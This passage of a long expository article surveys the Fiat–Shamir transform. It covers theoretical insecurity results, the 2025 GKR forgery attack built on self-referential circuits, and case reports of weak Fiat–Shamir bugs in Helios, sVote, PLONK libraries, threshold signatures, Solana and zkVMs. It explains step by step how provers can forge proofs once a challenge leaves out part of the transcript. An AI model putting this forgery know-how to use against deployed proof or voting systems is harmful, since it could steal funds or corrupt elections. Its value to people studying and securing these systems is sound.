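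With a random oracle the forgery fails, because the forger has no program that computes the oracle and so has nothing to commit to. Ananth, Bhaskar and colleagues explain the difference in *On the (In)security of Fischlin's Paradigm* (2013) by noting that after the transform, the hash function more or less acts as the verifier. Querying it is like restarting the verifier and trying new messages, which Barak's techniques can withstand. They are designed to fail against a prover that has the function's code, since that is like having the verifier's complete code, including its coins.

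In 1999, Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues noticed a more general conflict behind this. If true statements are hard to tell from false ones, a public-coin protocol for proving them can't be zero-knowledge against every verifier and also stay sound under the transform. Zero knowledge in this sense requires a simulator for every possible verifier, including a dishonest one that computes its challenges by hashing. A simulated conversation with that verifier is a transformed proof, produced without the prover. The simulator can't do noticeably worse on false statements, since otherwise running it would be a way to tell them from true ones, so it can also forge proofs of false statements.

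### Signatures that anyone can forge

To make digital signatures, Fiat and Shamir started from identification schemes, in which the owner of a secret key convinces a verifier in three messages that it has the key. To sign a document $M$, the owner hashes $\alpha$ together with $M$ and answers the resulting challenge. The signature is the complete conversation, which nobody without the key should be able to produce.

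Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003), proved that some secure identification schemes give insecure signatures with every hash function. In these schemes, the verifier also accepts anyone whose first message commits to a program that outputs the challenge. This doesn't help an impostor in a live conversation, because the verifier picks the challenge at random after receiving the commitment. A forger writes the hash function and the document $M$ into a program, commits to it, and hashes the commitment together with $M$ to get the challenge. The program outputs the same challenge, so the forger can sign any document without the secret key.

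Barak's protocol has more than three messages, and Goldwasser and Kalai needed several more tools to fit the argument about the committed program into three. The designer chooses the hash function after the scheme is fixed, and the forger puts the code of whichever function the designer chose into its program. Replacing a suspect hash function with a better one therefore does not prevent the forgery.

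Marc Fischlin proposed a different transform in 2005 that seemed to escape the problem. The prover runs several copies of the protocol, each with few possible challenges. In each copy, it tries the challenges in turn until a hash of the conversation ends in a given number of zeros. The hash is only a final check and does not supply the challenges. Ananth and colleagues nevertheless constructed a counterexample. Their protocol has a second mode in which the prover may include a hash function of its choice in its first message, and the verifier then accepts only if the challenge is the one this function singles out. This does not help a prover cheat a live verifier, who is unlikely to pick that challenge. But if Fischlin's transform uses the same function, the final check singles out exactly the challenge that the cheating prover can answer. The counterexample works for every hash function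 whose running time is below a limit fixed in advance.

The best argument for continuing to use the transform is that these protocols all contain an option that an honest prover never uses and a designer could leave out. Most cryptographers accept this argument. According to *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, soundness doesn't always carry over from random oracles to real functions, but a proof in the random oracle model generally counts as strong evidence and is enough for many practical uses. A 2025 attack on a GKR-based system weakened the argument because it needed no such option in the protocol.

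### One hash function for all proofs

Barak's full protocol and the signature schemes are only computationally sound. Hashing might work better for statistically sound proofs, because if $x$ is false, then for each $\alpha$ only a tiny fraction of challenges are "bad", meaning that the prover could answer them. The hash function only has to make it hard to find an $\alpha$ whose hash is a bad challenge for that $\alpha$. Boaz Barak, Yehuda Lindell and Salil Vadhan conjectured in 2003 that a single hash function could do this for every three-message public-coin proof.

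*Why “Fiat-Shamir for Proofs” Lacks a Proof?* (Bitansky, Dachman-Soled and colleagues, 2013) shows that the standard methods can't prove the conjecture. Nearly every assumption in cryptography is that no efficient attacker can win a particular game more than negligibly often, where a challenger sets a task such as factoring a number. A typical security proof is a black-box reduction, an efficient program that would win the game if it could query any successful forger, without using any knowledge of how the forger works. The paper constructs a forger that succeeds but takes far too long to run, and an efficient imitation that no reduction can tell from the real one by querying it. A reduction that wins the game by querying the forger must therefore also win by querying the imitation. The reduction and the imitation together form an efficient program that wins the game, so the assumption is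 false.

This rules out a proof for a universal hash function from any assumption of this form. For many specific protocols, Bitansky and colleagues rule out proofs from games with an efficient challenger. They stress that neither result refutes the conjecture, which they call highly believable. *Fiat-Shamir for Proofs Lacks a Proof* (2022) extends the barrier to provers and verifiers that share entangled quantum particles.

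In *From Obfuscation to the Security of Fiat-Shamir for Proofs*, Kalai, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) constructed a hash function that is secure for proofs, but they had to make much stronger assumptions. These concern obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. They describe their function as far from practical.

### Hash functions for restricted classes

Results that require less of the hash function are more usable. A family of hash functions is correlation-intractable for a relation $R$ if no efficient program, given a random member $h$ of the family, can find an input $a$ such that the pair $(a,h(a))$ is in $R$. For the transform, $R$ pairs each first message with its bad challenges. In the sum-check example modulo 101, the false line $59+89X$ has the bad challenge 10, where it crosses the true line $4X$. A forger needs a false line that hashes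 to the point where it crosses the true line. With only 101 challenges, the forger would soon find one by trial and error, so the property can hold only when bad challenges are extremely rare.

No real hash function can have this property for every such relation. Let $R$ consist of the pairs $(a,b)$ where $a$ contains a program and $b$ is the output of that program on input $a$. Each $a$ has only one $b$, so $R$ is as sparse as possible. But a forger can choose an $a$ that contains the program for $h$, and then the pair $(a, h(a))$ is in $R$. This is the prediction trick again, and it needs a relation that takes at least as much work to compute as the hash function. A designer can therefore hope to avoid it when the bad challenges are easier to compute than the hash.

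Holmgren and colleagues report that before 2016 there were constructions only for very simple relations. By 2019 researchers had built hash functions for a useful class of proofs, assuming that it is hard to solve linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors (the learning with errors problem). In these proofs, each first message has only polynomially many bad challenges, and an efficient program can list them, if necessary using a secret trapdoor. The trapdoor is used only in the security proof.

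Manuel Blum's protocol for showing that a graph has a cycle through all its points fits this description. One copy has a single bad challenge, and a hundred copies run in parallel have only one bad combined challenge, because the forger needs the bad one in every copy. The best-known zero-knowledge protocol doesn't fit, because it has too many bad challenges. Its prover commits to a colouring of a graph in three colours, the verifier picks a line, and the prover reveals the colours at its two ends. If the graph has 100 lines and the colouring is wrong at only one, 99 of the 100 challenges are bad. Each further copy multiplies that number by 99, so the list soon becomes too long to write out.

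Holmgren and colleagues handled such protocols using error-correcting codes. The prover's commitments are encryptions, and the trapdoor is the decryption key, which lets its holder read the colouring and recognise a bad challenge without listing them all. Their hash functions work for parallel copies of every protocol in which the prover commits to a string and then reveals the parts the verifier picks, and of many protocols with round-by-round soundness. Because of the conflict that Dwork and colleagues noticed, this also settled a question that had been open for over 30 years, by showing that enough parallel copies of the colouring protocol with these commitments are not zero-knowledge.

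The main gap is in very short proofs. In Joe Kilian's protocol, from which many practical systems descend, the prover commits to a long proof with a short fingerprint and then reveals a few parts of the proof. An encryption is at least as long as what it hides, so the encryption-based method can't produce a fingerprint shorter than the proof. Holmgren and colleagues call finding a secure transform of Kilian's protocol a fundamental open problem.

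A few protocols make forgery so hard that the hash function needs almost no special properties. In *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?* (2021), Chen, Lombardi and colleagues proved that an identification scheme based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) stays sound, for randomly chosen keys, even when the "hash" just writes the first message in binary. The prover can then easily predict its challenges, but answering them for a false claim still requires solving a hard lattice problem. The researchers also proved that other natural protocols need a cryptographically strong hash function.

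### A fixed function with no random key

Most of these constructions draw the hash function at random from a family after the protocol is fixed, then publish it. *Fiat-Shamir in the Plain Model from Derandomization* (Chen, Rothblum and Tell, 2024) removes this randomness. Its verifier is a fixed program that tosses no coins and reads a single document. The paper proves, under a strong assumption, that this verifier can check every statement in PSPACE.

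This is consistent with the theorem that a verifier without coins can only check NP statements, because that theorem assumes that no false statement has a document that passes. Here, unless NP equals PSPACE, some false statements do have such documents, and Chen and colleagues show only that they are hard to find. If the honest prover needs time $T$, no program running in time polynomial in $T$ finds one, except with negligible probability. So a cheat may use far more time than the honest prover and still fail. In their subtitle, Chen and colleagues ask whether efficient algorithms "believe" that NP equals PSPACE, because such an algorithm would almost never find a counterexample.

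The assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard for machines with limited memory, meaning that no efficient program can find even one input on which a given low-memory machine computes the function correctly. This has the same form as correlation intractability. In protocols like sum-check, a machine with limited memory can compute the bad challenges, so if the function supplies the challenges, a forger can't find a message whose challenge is bad. The assumption is new and much less tested than the hardness of factoring or of learning with errors.

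The theorem also covers only uniform algorithms, meaning a single program of fixed size for inputs of every length. An attacker with separate built-in information for each length could store a false statement and a document that passes verification, and a verifier with no random key cannot prevent this. In practice, a prover that found such a document once, by luck or after a very long search, could keep reusing it.

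## A constructed attack on a widely used proof system

The forgeries described so far need a protocol designed to fail once a hash function replaces the verifier. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows how to forge proofs in a standard protocol that companies use, with any hash function. The protocol is based on GKR, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum.

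The work grew out of a planned bounty, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025). Blockchains run slowly, so they leave most computations to outside computers and require Fiat–Shamir proofs of the results. The Ethereum Foundation wanted to reward anyone who could break such a proof when it used Poseidon, a popular hash function. Entrants could choose the protocol. In October 2024 the foundation asked Ron Rothblum, Guy's brother, to review the announcement. Rothblum thought the terms were too loose, because cryptographers had known for decades about protocols that fail with any hash function. The foundation's cryptographers had never heard of that work, and this exchange led to the collaboration.

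### From a circuit's output to its input

A prover uses GKR to show that a large circuit produces a certain output, which the verifier can check without running the circuit. The circuit's gates form layers, and each gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer below, modulo a prime $p$.

To do this, it treats the values in each layer as a polynomial. Two values $v_0$ and $v_1$ become the line $\hat v(X)=v_0(1-X)+v_1X$, which equals $v_0$ at 0 and $v_1$ at 1. A layer with $2^k$ values becomes its multilinear extension, the polynomial in $k$ variables, with degree at most one in each, that takes those values at the 0/1 points. If two layers differ anywhere, their extensions agree on at most a fraction $k/p$ of all points, so checking one random point almost always reveals the difference.

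The protocol then works down through the circuit:

1. The prover claims that the output is $y$. The verifier draws a random point $r$ and computes $\hat y(r)$ from the claimed output.
2. The prover has to defend the claim that the extension of the true output layer also has this value at $r$. That value is a sum over pairs of gates in the layer below.
3. The two parties run sum-check on this sum. It ends with claims about the lower layer's extension at two random points. The verifier merges them into one, much as Lund and colleagues' verifier merged claims about permanents.
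4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer until the claim concerns the circuit's input, which the verifier checks directly.

Writing $V_i$ for the values in layer $i$, with layer $i+1$ below it, the sum in step 2 is

$$\hat V_i(r)=\sum_{a,b}\Big[\mathrm{add}_i(r,a,b)\big(V_{i+1}(a)+V_{i+1}(b)\big)+\mathrm{mul}_i(r,a,b)\,V_{i+1}(a)\,V_{i+1}(b)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{add}_i(g,a,b)$ is 1 if gate $g$ adds the outputs of gates $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. The function $\mathrm{mul}_i$ is defined the same way for multiplication. Both describe only the wiring, and they too extend to polynomials.

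A lying prover needs a lucky challenge at some point as the protocol moves down through the circuit's layers. For a circuit with 50 layers of about a million gates each, and a field with $2^{128}$ elements, the chance of getting at least one is below $2^{-115}$. This would be small enough for the Fiat–Shamir version too if the hash function behaved like a random oracle.

In practice, a prover usually wants to show that it has *some* input that makes the circuit produce $y$. The input then has a public part $x$ and a witness $w$, which may be secret or very long. The prover begins by sending a polynomial commitment to $w$, a short message that fixes $w$ and later lets the prover demonstrate the value of its extension at any single point. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the first challenge is

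$$r=h(\langle C\rangle,\,x,\,y,\,\alpha),$$

where $\langle C\rangle$ is a short digest of the circuit and $\alpha$ is the commitment to the witness. The prover never commits to the values in the layers between input and output. Khovratovich and colleagues call this one of GKR's most compelling features, and it is also what their attack exploits.

### An output that is right at one point

The forger claims that some witness makes a circuit $C^*$ output the pair $(0,0)$. The extension of $(0,0)$ is zero everywhere, so the forger only has to show that the true output's extension is zero at $r$. The forger therefore wants the circuit to output $(r,r-1)$, whose extension is the line $r-X$.

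The forger cannot simply work out the challenge and then write it into the circuit, or supply it through the public input or the witness. As Green explains in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, all of these go into the hash, so changing any of them changes the challenge.

Khovratovich and colleagues avoid the circle by making the circuit compute the challenge itself. $C^*$ has no public input, and it does the following with its witness $w$:

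1. It treats $w$ as the digest of some circuit.
2. It computes the commitment $\alpha=\mathrm{comm}(w)$.
3. It computes $\gamma=h(w,(0,0),\alpha)$.
4. It outputs $(\gamma,\gamma-1)$.

The two outputs always differ by one, so no witness can make $C^*$ output $(0,0)$. The forger can write this circuit without knowing any challenge. After writing it, the forger computes the digest $\langle C^*\rangle$ and uses it as the witness. Step 3 now hashes the same input that the verifier will hash, so $\gamma$ equals $r$.

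Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and the hash comes out as 10. The circuit's true output is $(10,9)$, and its extension is $10-X$. The verifier compares this with the claimed output's extension only at the point 10, where both are zero. The claim that passes to the next layer is therefore true, so the forger can finish the proof by following the honest prover's instructions, and later challenges can't expose the forgery. The attack always works on the first attempt.

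The forger submits a statement whose true output depends on the challenge, whatever it is, so it doesn't need to guess a coin, search for a favourable challenge or find a weakness in the hash function. In Barak's protocol, a correct prediction helps the prover because the rules include an option for it. GKR has no such option, but it can verify general computations, including the one that produces the verifier's next challenge. Against a live verifier, $C^*$ would be useless, because $r$ would equal $\gamma$ with probability only $1/p$.

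### The depth condition

$C^*$ has to be a circuit that the protocol accepts, and the protocol limits how many layers a circuit may have. Suppose the hash function needs $d_h$ layers and the commitment scheme needs $d_{\mathrm{comm}}$. Theorem 1 of Khovratovich and colleagues shows that the protocol is unsound if it admits circuits of depth

$$d=d_h+d_{\mathrm{comm}}+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a fixed number of extra layers. The theorem is about adaptive soundness, which means that the prover may choose the circuit after it has seen the hash function and the commitment scheme.

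The attack takes any hash function and then picks a circuit deep enough to compute it. A designer may still be able to work in the opposite order, starting from a class of circuits and building a suitable hash function for it. Jawale, Kalai and colleagues did this in 2021 for GKR without a witness. Their proof covers circuits that a program with very little memory can generate, and assumes that the learning with errors problem is hard even for attackers with much more than polynomial time.

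### Rewriting an honest circuit

The second attack starts from a useful circuit $C$, because a forger gains nothing from a claim about a circuit that does little but hash its own digest. Given $C$, a public input $x^*$ and any false output $y^*$ the forger chooses, the attack produces a circuit that gives the same output as $C$ on every input, but for which the forger can prove that the output on $x^*$ is $y^*$.

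The new circuit ends with a small selector that takes four entries and returns

$$(a-b)(c-d)+d.$$

If $a=b$, the selector returns $d$, and if $a=b+1$, it returns $c$. The new circuit first runs $C$ to get the true output $y$. It then computes a number $\gamma$ and passes $(\gamma,\,\gamma-1,\,y,\,y^*)$ to the selector. The first entry is always one more than the second, so the selector returns $y$ for every $\gamma$.

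The forger claims that the output is $y^*$. For the top part of the proof, it behaves as if the selector's entries had been $(0,\,0,\,y,\,y^*)$, since with those entries the output really would be $y^*$. An honest GKR proof about this invented layer ends with a claim about its extension at some point $r'$. The invented layer and the real one differ only in their first two entries, and the difference between their extensions is, up to sign,

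$$(\gamma-z_1)\prod_{i\ge2}(1-z_i).$$

This is zero at every point whose first coordinate is $\gamma$, so the forger needs $\gamma$ to be the first coordinate of $r'$. To find that coordinate, the circuit takes its own digest as the witness and simulates the top part of the proof, computing the honest prover's messages and using the hash function to generate the verifier's. It uses the result as $\gamma$. The claim about the invented layer is then also true of the real one, and the forger continues honestly from there.

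Quanta Magazine illustrates this with a program that grades homework. The altered program gives every student the same grade as the original, yet a student can use it to prove that wrong answers were marked "correct". Khovratovich and colleagues conclude that any guarantee for the transformed protocol has to depend on how a circuit is written, not just on the function it computes.

### Circuits that nobody tampered with

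Rejecting any circuit that contains the hash function or the commitment scheme is not a complete defence, because some circuits can run whatever program the prover supplies as part of the witness. These circuits contain no hash function in their own wiring, and a designer can fix them long before anyone chooses the hash function.

Khovratovich and colleagues give two examples. The first is a circuit that simulates a general-purpose computer for up to $M$ steps, with the program as its witness. The circuit interprets the program's result as a number $\gamma$ and outputs $(\gamma,\gamma-1)$. The forger supplies a quine, a program that can reproduce its own code. Since that code is also the witness, the program can compute the commitment to it and then the challenge. For any efficient hash function and commitment scheme, the attack succeeds once $M$ is large enough, but the circuit must be very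 deep, which makes the attack impractical.

The second circuit is more efficient. Its witness has two parts: a description of another GKR circuit and the input on which to run it. The forger must put a fingerprint of the description in the input without creating another circular dependency. Many commitment schemes make this easy because they are additive, meaning that the commitment to the whole witness is the sum of the commitments to its parts. The forger commits to the description first and puts that commitment in the input, where it replaces the circuit's digest from the basic attack. This works for commitments based on elliptic curves or lattices. Khovratovich and colleagues couldn't apply it directly to FRI, a family of schemes built from hash functions, but many modern FRI-based protocols commit to several polynomials separately, and those are vulnerable too.

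### Contrived or practical?

Unlike earlier counterexamples, which used contrived protocols, this attack applies to an ordinary protocol with a contrived circuit. The dispute is therefore about whether a prover could get such a circuit into use.

Khovratovich and colleagues point out that recursive proofs normally use circuits containing the hash function. A recursive proof shows that the prover has checked another proof, so its circuit contains the other proof's verifier, including the hash function that computes the challenges. Such a circuit isn't malicious, since it doesn't use the hash to adjust its own output. But a system that banned hash functions from its circuits would also have to give up recursion. Hashing is a common workload even without recursion. Polyhedra Network's *Introducing Expander* advertises a GKR-based system by its speed at proving Keccak, the hash function that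 Ethereum uses. The system proves 4,500 runs of Keccak's core step per second on a single Apple computer.

Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting as theory but doesn't expect practical attacks. Schneier writes that it extends a known problem to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" situations and makes general security proofs for the transform impossible. However, Goldwasser and Kalai's signature schemes had already ruled out a proof that covers every protocol. Green, in *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, likewise calls the attack real but "wildly contrived". The later post adds that people sometimes turn an apparently useless vulnerability into one that matters, and gives the rewriting of honest circuits as an example.

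Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine were similarly divided. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University worries more about bugs in implementations of the transform, at least in the near term. He thinks users are unlikely to choose a program that contains the malicious part, because other programs would probably be more efficient. Ran Canetti of Boston University considers the attack "probably" serious. Programmers often modify code to run on other systems, and because complex code is hard to audit, an attacker might slip the malicious part in unnoticed. Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University believes someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

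A prover cannot carry out these attacks if the verifier's side writes a shallow circuit for one fixed task. But if provers may submit their own programs, or the circuit runs whatever program the witness contains, an attacker can choose the contrived circuit, and Thaler's argument about efficiency offers little protection. At a conference two months after the attack appeared, Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues (2025) listed it as a theoretical attack with practical implications, separately from vulnerabilities found in practice.

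### Making the challenge harder to compute

Khovratovich and colleagues suggest keeping the circuits too weak to compute the hash function. A designer can make the hash deeper, perhaps by applying it several times, or make the circuits shallower by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. The researchers know of no attack on a protocol with these restrictions, but whether such protocols are secure is an open question. Polyhedra's Expander used a version of the system they attacked. They notified Polyhedra shortly before publishing in January 2025, and the company quickly released a patch based on a modification they had proposed.

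Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, object that this remedy defeats the purpose of the proof. The verifier has to compute the hash itself, so a hash harder to compute than the circuit makes checking the proof more work than running the circuit. The prover also influences what goes into the hash, and a function that is hard to compute in general may be easy on inputs an attacker picks.

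Their own variant, XFS, makes the challenge slow to compute but quick to check. The prover hashes the transcript to get a puzzle $z$, solves the puzzle, and then hashes the transcript together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle must take more computation than the circuit can perform, so the circuit can compute the puzzle but not its solution. The prover can't pass the solution in through the witness either, because $z$ depends on the circuit and on the commitment to the witness, so the prover learns it only after fixing both.

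In the simplest version, the solver writes a long list, $(z,1),(z,2)$ and so on, and hashes the entries together in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. A hash of the root selects 128 entries, and the solver reveals them along with the hashes that connect them to the root. For a list of a million entries, solving takes about two million hashes and checking takes fewer than 3,000. If a circuit could process only half the list, the chance that all 128 selected entries fell in that half would be about $2^{-128}$. Bitcoin's puzzle, finding an input whose hash starts with enough zeros, wouldn't work here because a lucky guess solves it too often.

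Arnon and Yogev prove that XFS is secure for suitable three-message protocols in an idealised model where everyone, including the circuit, can query the random oracle. The ordinary transform fails in that model, so the model captures this kind of attack. The proof does not cover GKR, because GKR's verifier needs a short description of the circuit, and a circuit that contains a random oracle has none. XFS blocks the known attack on GKR, and Arnon and Yogev offer their theorem as evidence, though not proof, that other attacks would need new ideas.

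### The attack spreads to other systems

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) extended the attack to systems in which a program outputs the statement to be proved. Many modern systems convert a user's ordinary program into a list of equations (in a format called R1CS) for the prover to satisfy. If the first challenge comes from a hash of the program, the program can compute that challenge while it generates the equations, and produce ones that fit a proof the forger has already prepared. Fenzi shows that variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, fail in this way when the conversion is expressive enough.

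The remedy here is simpler. The verifier derives the first challenge from the generated equations instead of the program, so the forger has to fix the equations before learning the challenge. Fenzi proves that this makes the system as sound as the same protocol for equations that no program generated. This remedy doesn't help GKR, where the hash already includes a digest of the circuit but not the circuit's true output.

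Some developers have adapted their systems or warned their users. In *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), including Yogev, reviewed Google's GKR-based system Longfellow and found that it takes adequate measures against the recent attacks. Longfellow's prover commits to a masked GKR transcript and then uses a second proof system to show that the GKR verifier would have accepted it. LambdaClass' *Interactive Proof Implementation in Rust* presents a GKR program for teaching and warns readers not to use it in production.

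The interactive protocol remains sound. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves soundness for one application of GKR, and a computer has checked the central part of the proof. The proof assumes that the verifier draws each challenge uniformly and independently of the others, and it does not cover the Fiat–Shamir version.

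## Case reports: faulty challenges in deployed software

The GKR attack works even on software that follows the protocol exactly. Researchers have repeatedly found a simpler problem in deployed systems, where the program hashes the transcript to compute a challenge but leaves out a value that the verifier's check depends on. The prover can then compute the challenge first and choose the missing value afterwards.

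### Choosing the statement last

The commonest mistake is to hash the prover's messages but not the statement. Claus Schnorr's identification protocol shows why this matters. Here it is with very small numbers, where all arithmetic is modulo 23, except that exponents are modulo 11 because $2^{11}=1$. The owner of a secret number $x$ publishes the key $X=2^x$ and proves that it knows $x$:

1. The prover picks a random $a$ and sends $A=2^a$.
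2. The verifier sends a random challenge $c$.
3. The prover answers with $f=a+cx$.
4. The verifier checks that $2^f=A\cdot X^c$.

Suppose a program replaces the verifier with a hash of $A$ alone. A forger picks $A=13$ without knowing its exponent, and the hash gives $c=3$. The forger then picks $f=5$ and solves the check, $2^5=13\cdot X^3$, for the key $X$. This gives $X^3=6$, and raising both sides to the fourth power gives $X=8$. The forger publishes 8 as its key, with a valid proof that it knows the secret exponent. Anyone can see that $8=2^3$, but if the numbers were hundreds of digits long, nobody, including the forger, could find the exponent. If the program had hashed $X$ together with $A$, choosing $X=8$ would have changed the challenge.

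Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi (2012), in *How Not to Prove Yourself*, call the version that omits the statement "weak" and the one that includes it "strong". The weak version is safe if the key is fixed before the forger starts, as it is for ordinary signatures, but it fails when the prover can choose the statement. Bernhard and colleagues proved the strong version secure for a large class of three-message protocols, with the hash function modelled as a random oracle, so the failures of weak implementations are not evidence against correctly built ones.

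### Electronic voting

Bernhard and colleagues found the weak version in Helios, a voting system that the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) and several universities had used in real elections. Helios adds up encrypted votes and decrypts only the total, so each ballot comes with a proof that it contains either 0 or 1 vote for each candidate.

The hash that produced the challenge left out the election's public key and the encrypted vote. Corrupt election officials could prepare a proof, compute its challenge, and then solve for a key and a ballot that made the proof pass. The ballot could contain any number of votes for a candidate, even a negative number, and no one could distinguish its proof from an ordinary one. The officials could do this for only one ballot per election because they had to fit the key to that ballot's challenge. A dishonest official could also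 prove a false decryption of the total, which would leave the election with no result and no way to tell who was responsible.

The attacks worked on the version of Helios then in use. Bernhard and colleagues concluded that forged ballots could not have changed the IACR's 2010 election or the election of the Université catholique de Louvain's president, partly because voters there could choose only a limited number of candidates. Their fix was to hash the statement as well and reject repeated ciphertexts.

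Seven years later, the same mistake turned up in sVote, Swiss Post's proposed system for Swiss government elections. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed that its decryption service could prove false decryptions. A longer paper with the same title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues (2020), added an attack by the voter's own computer. Each voter receives a paper sheet with a secret code for every option. After voting, the voter compares the code that the server returns with the one on the sheet. The computer has to prove that the encrypted vote matches the data from which the server computes the code, but the hash used to compute the challenge left out the encrypted vote. A malicious program could prepare the data for the voter's real choice, compute the challenge, and then solve for an encrypted vote that passed the check. The voter would see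 the right code, but the vote would decrypt to nonsense.

Haines and colleagues note that a security report on sVote described a decryption proof that appears to be correct, but that the software implemented a different one. Because of their findings, Switzerland used no version of sVote in its May 2019 referendum or its October 2019 federal elections. The problems were found because Swiss law requires a public review of such systems. Many other countries use the same supplier but do not publish the code, so outsiders cannot check it for the same mistake.

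### Frozen Heart and the 2023 survey

In *Serving up zero-knowledge proofs* (2021), the security firm Trail of Bits pointed to the Fiat-Shamir transform as a source of bugs. In April 2022 it disclosed critical flaws in several proof systems and named this class of mistake "Frozen Heart". It said the flaws let malicious users forge proofs of random statements. Such forgeries can still do harm, because the forger can often choose most of the statement and leave only one part random.

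Suppose a program has two public outputs, and the verifier checks them only through the line $v_0(1-X)+v_1X$ at a challenge $r$, modulo 101. The true outputs are 4 and 7. If the hash that produces $r$ omits the outputs and gives $r=10$, the line's value at $r$ is 34. A forger can choose any first output, such as 50, and solve for the second, which must then be 8. The outputs $(50,8)$ also give 34, so the same proof passes.

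In *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov (2024) explain how a forger can profit from this in PLONK, a widely used proof system. A private payment system normally includes a random number in each transaction to prevent double spending. The forger can choose the amount, then set the random number to whatever value the equation requires.

Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source software and found 36 implementations with the weak version of Fiat-Shamir, affecting 12 proof systems. The mistake is common, but these counts don't give a failure rate for deployed systems, because the survey covered only public code, some of which may never have protected anything valuable. A flawed library also doesn't always make the application around it exploitable. *Weak Fiat Shamir attacks on modern proof systems*, a talk by Miller, Wright and colleagues based on the survey, reports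 that some applications were clearly exploitable, including transactions that use PLONK or Bulletproofs, while outside constraints seemed to block the attack in others.

### Other ways to lose control of the challenge

A program that hashes the statement can still accept forged proofs if it leaves out some of the prover's messages. Nguyen and colleagues found that SnarkJS, a programming library, computed most of its PLONK challenges from only the prover's latest message. A forger could therefore choose a late message first and then fit the earlier ones to its challenge. The flaw lasted from May 2021 to May 2023, and nearly 5,400 projects on GitHub used the library. The maintainers had already planned a fix when Nguyen and colleagues reported the problem. No one knows whether the flaw caused any losses.

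A program can also hash everything and still fail because it joins the values ambiguously. If it separates values with commas, the lists ["7,7", "7"] and ["7", "7,7"] both become "7,7,7" and have the same hash. Nguyen's team found this mistake in software for threshold signatures, where several parties share control of a signing key. One proof in these systems uses 128 one-bit challenges. The forger prepares some entries that it can answer if the bit is 0 and others that it can answer if the bit is 1, choosing them so that the joined string is the same in any order. It computes the hash and then rearranges the entries to match the bits. If it prepares 64 of each kind, this works for about 7% of hashes, so it needs about 14 attempts on average. A malicious participant could then recover the group's private key from a single signature. As of mid-2023, affected libraries included those maintained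 by Binance and Thorchain.

Other threshold-signature libraries replaced the 128 small challenges with a single large one to save time. This didn't reduce the soundness error the way their developers expected it to, and a useful forgery could still succeed about once in $2^{32}$ attempts. Because the challenge comes from a hash, a forger can make those four billion attempts in private.

### Solana's confidential transfers

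The blockchain Solana offers transfers with encrypted amounts, and its ZK ElGamal Proof program checks that the encrypted numbers are consistent. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, a researcher known as LonelySloth reported on April 16, 2025 that the program left some components of its proofs out of the hash that generates the challenge. An attacker could have created unlimited tokens or withdrawn them from any account. Engineers began distributing a patch the next day, then found a similar mistake elsewhere in the code and wrote a second patch. By the evening of April 18, operators with a large enough share of the network had installed both. Auditors had reviewed the program before the report, and the foundation knows of no exploit.

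On June 10, a researcher at the security firm zkSecurity reported another omission in the same program. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that the omission concerned transfer fees. A fee is either a percentage of the amount or a fixed maximum, and the sender proves that one of these is correct without revealing which. In this kind of proof, the prover chooses part of the challenge. The program did not hash that part before computing a second random number, $w$, which it used to combine several equations into one.

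Combining equations is normally safe because their errors are very unlikely to cancel for a random $w$. But a prover that knows $w$ can choose errors that cancel. For example, if $w=3$, errors of 6 and $-2$ cancel in the sum $6+3\cdot(-2)$. The attacker could have used this to avoid the fee, create tokens or destroy someone else's. The fix was one line of code that adds the missing value to the hash.

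This time, the developers disabled confidential transfers on June 11 and the whole proof program on June 19, until auditors could examine it further. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on this second flaw again reports no known exploit. It adds that hardly anyone used the feature and that no major stablecoin that had set it up had activated it for users. Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025) describes a further audit from August 21 to September 23, which found no high- or medium-severity vulnerabilities.

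### Six more systems in 2026

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (March 2026) described the same kind of omission in six systems, most of them zkVMs, which prove that a program ran correctly.

| System | Left out of the hash | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | The sums claimed at the start of sum-check | September 2025 | October 3, 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's claimed total in a consistency check | October 2025 | October 24, 2025 |
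| Cairo-M | Public data, including the program's output and final state | October 2025 | October 31, 2025 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | December 29, 2025 |
| Expander | Public inputs | November 2025 | January 21, 2026 |
| Ceno | Claimed results for memory reads, writes and lookups | November 2025 | March 5, 2026 |

The sum-check example modulo 101, in which a forger claimed that a sum was 5 instead of 4 and sent the line $59+89X$, shows what went wrong in Jolt. To save space, a prover can send only the 59 and let the verifier work out the 89 from the claimed sum. If the program doesn't hash the claimed sum, the challenge depends only on the 59. Suppose the challenge is 10. The forger then solves for the sum that makes its line cross the true line $4X$ at 10, and gets 5. Jolt has several such claims that depend on each other, so a forger has to solve a small system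 of equations. OtterSec challenged readers to use the flaws in Jolt and Nexus to prove that they had found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

Polyhedra had patched Expander against the GKR attack a year earlier, but the new flaw was an ordinary programming mistake.

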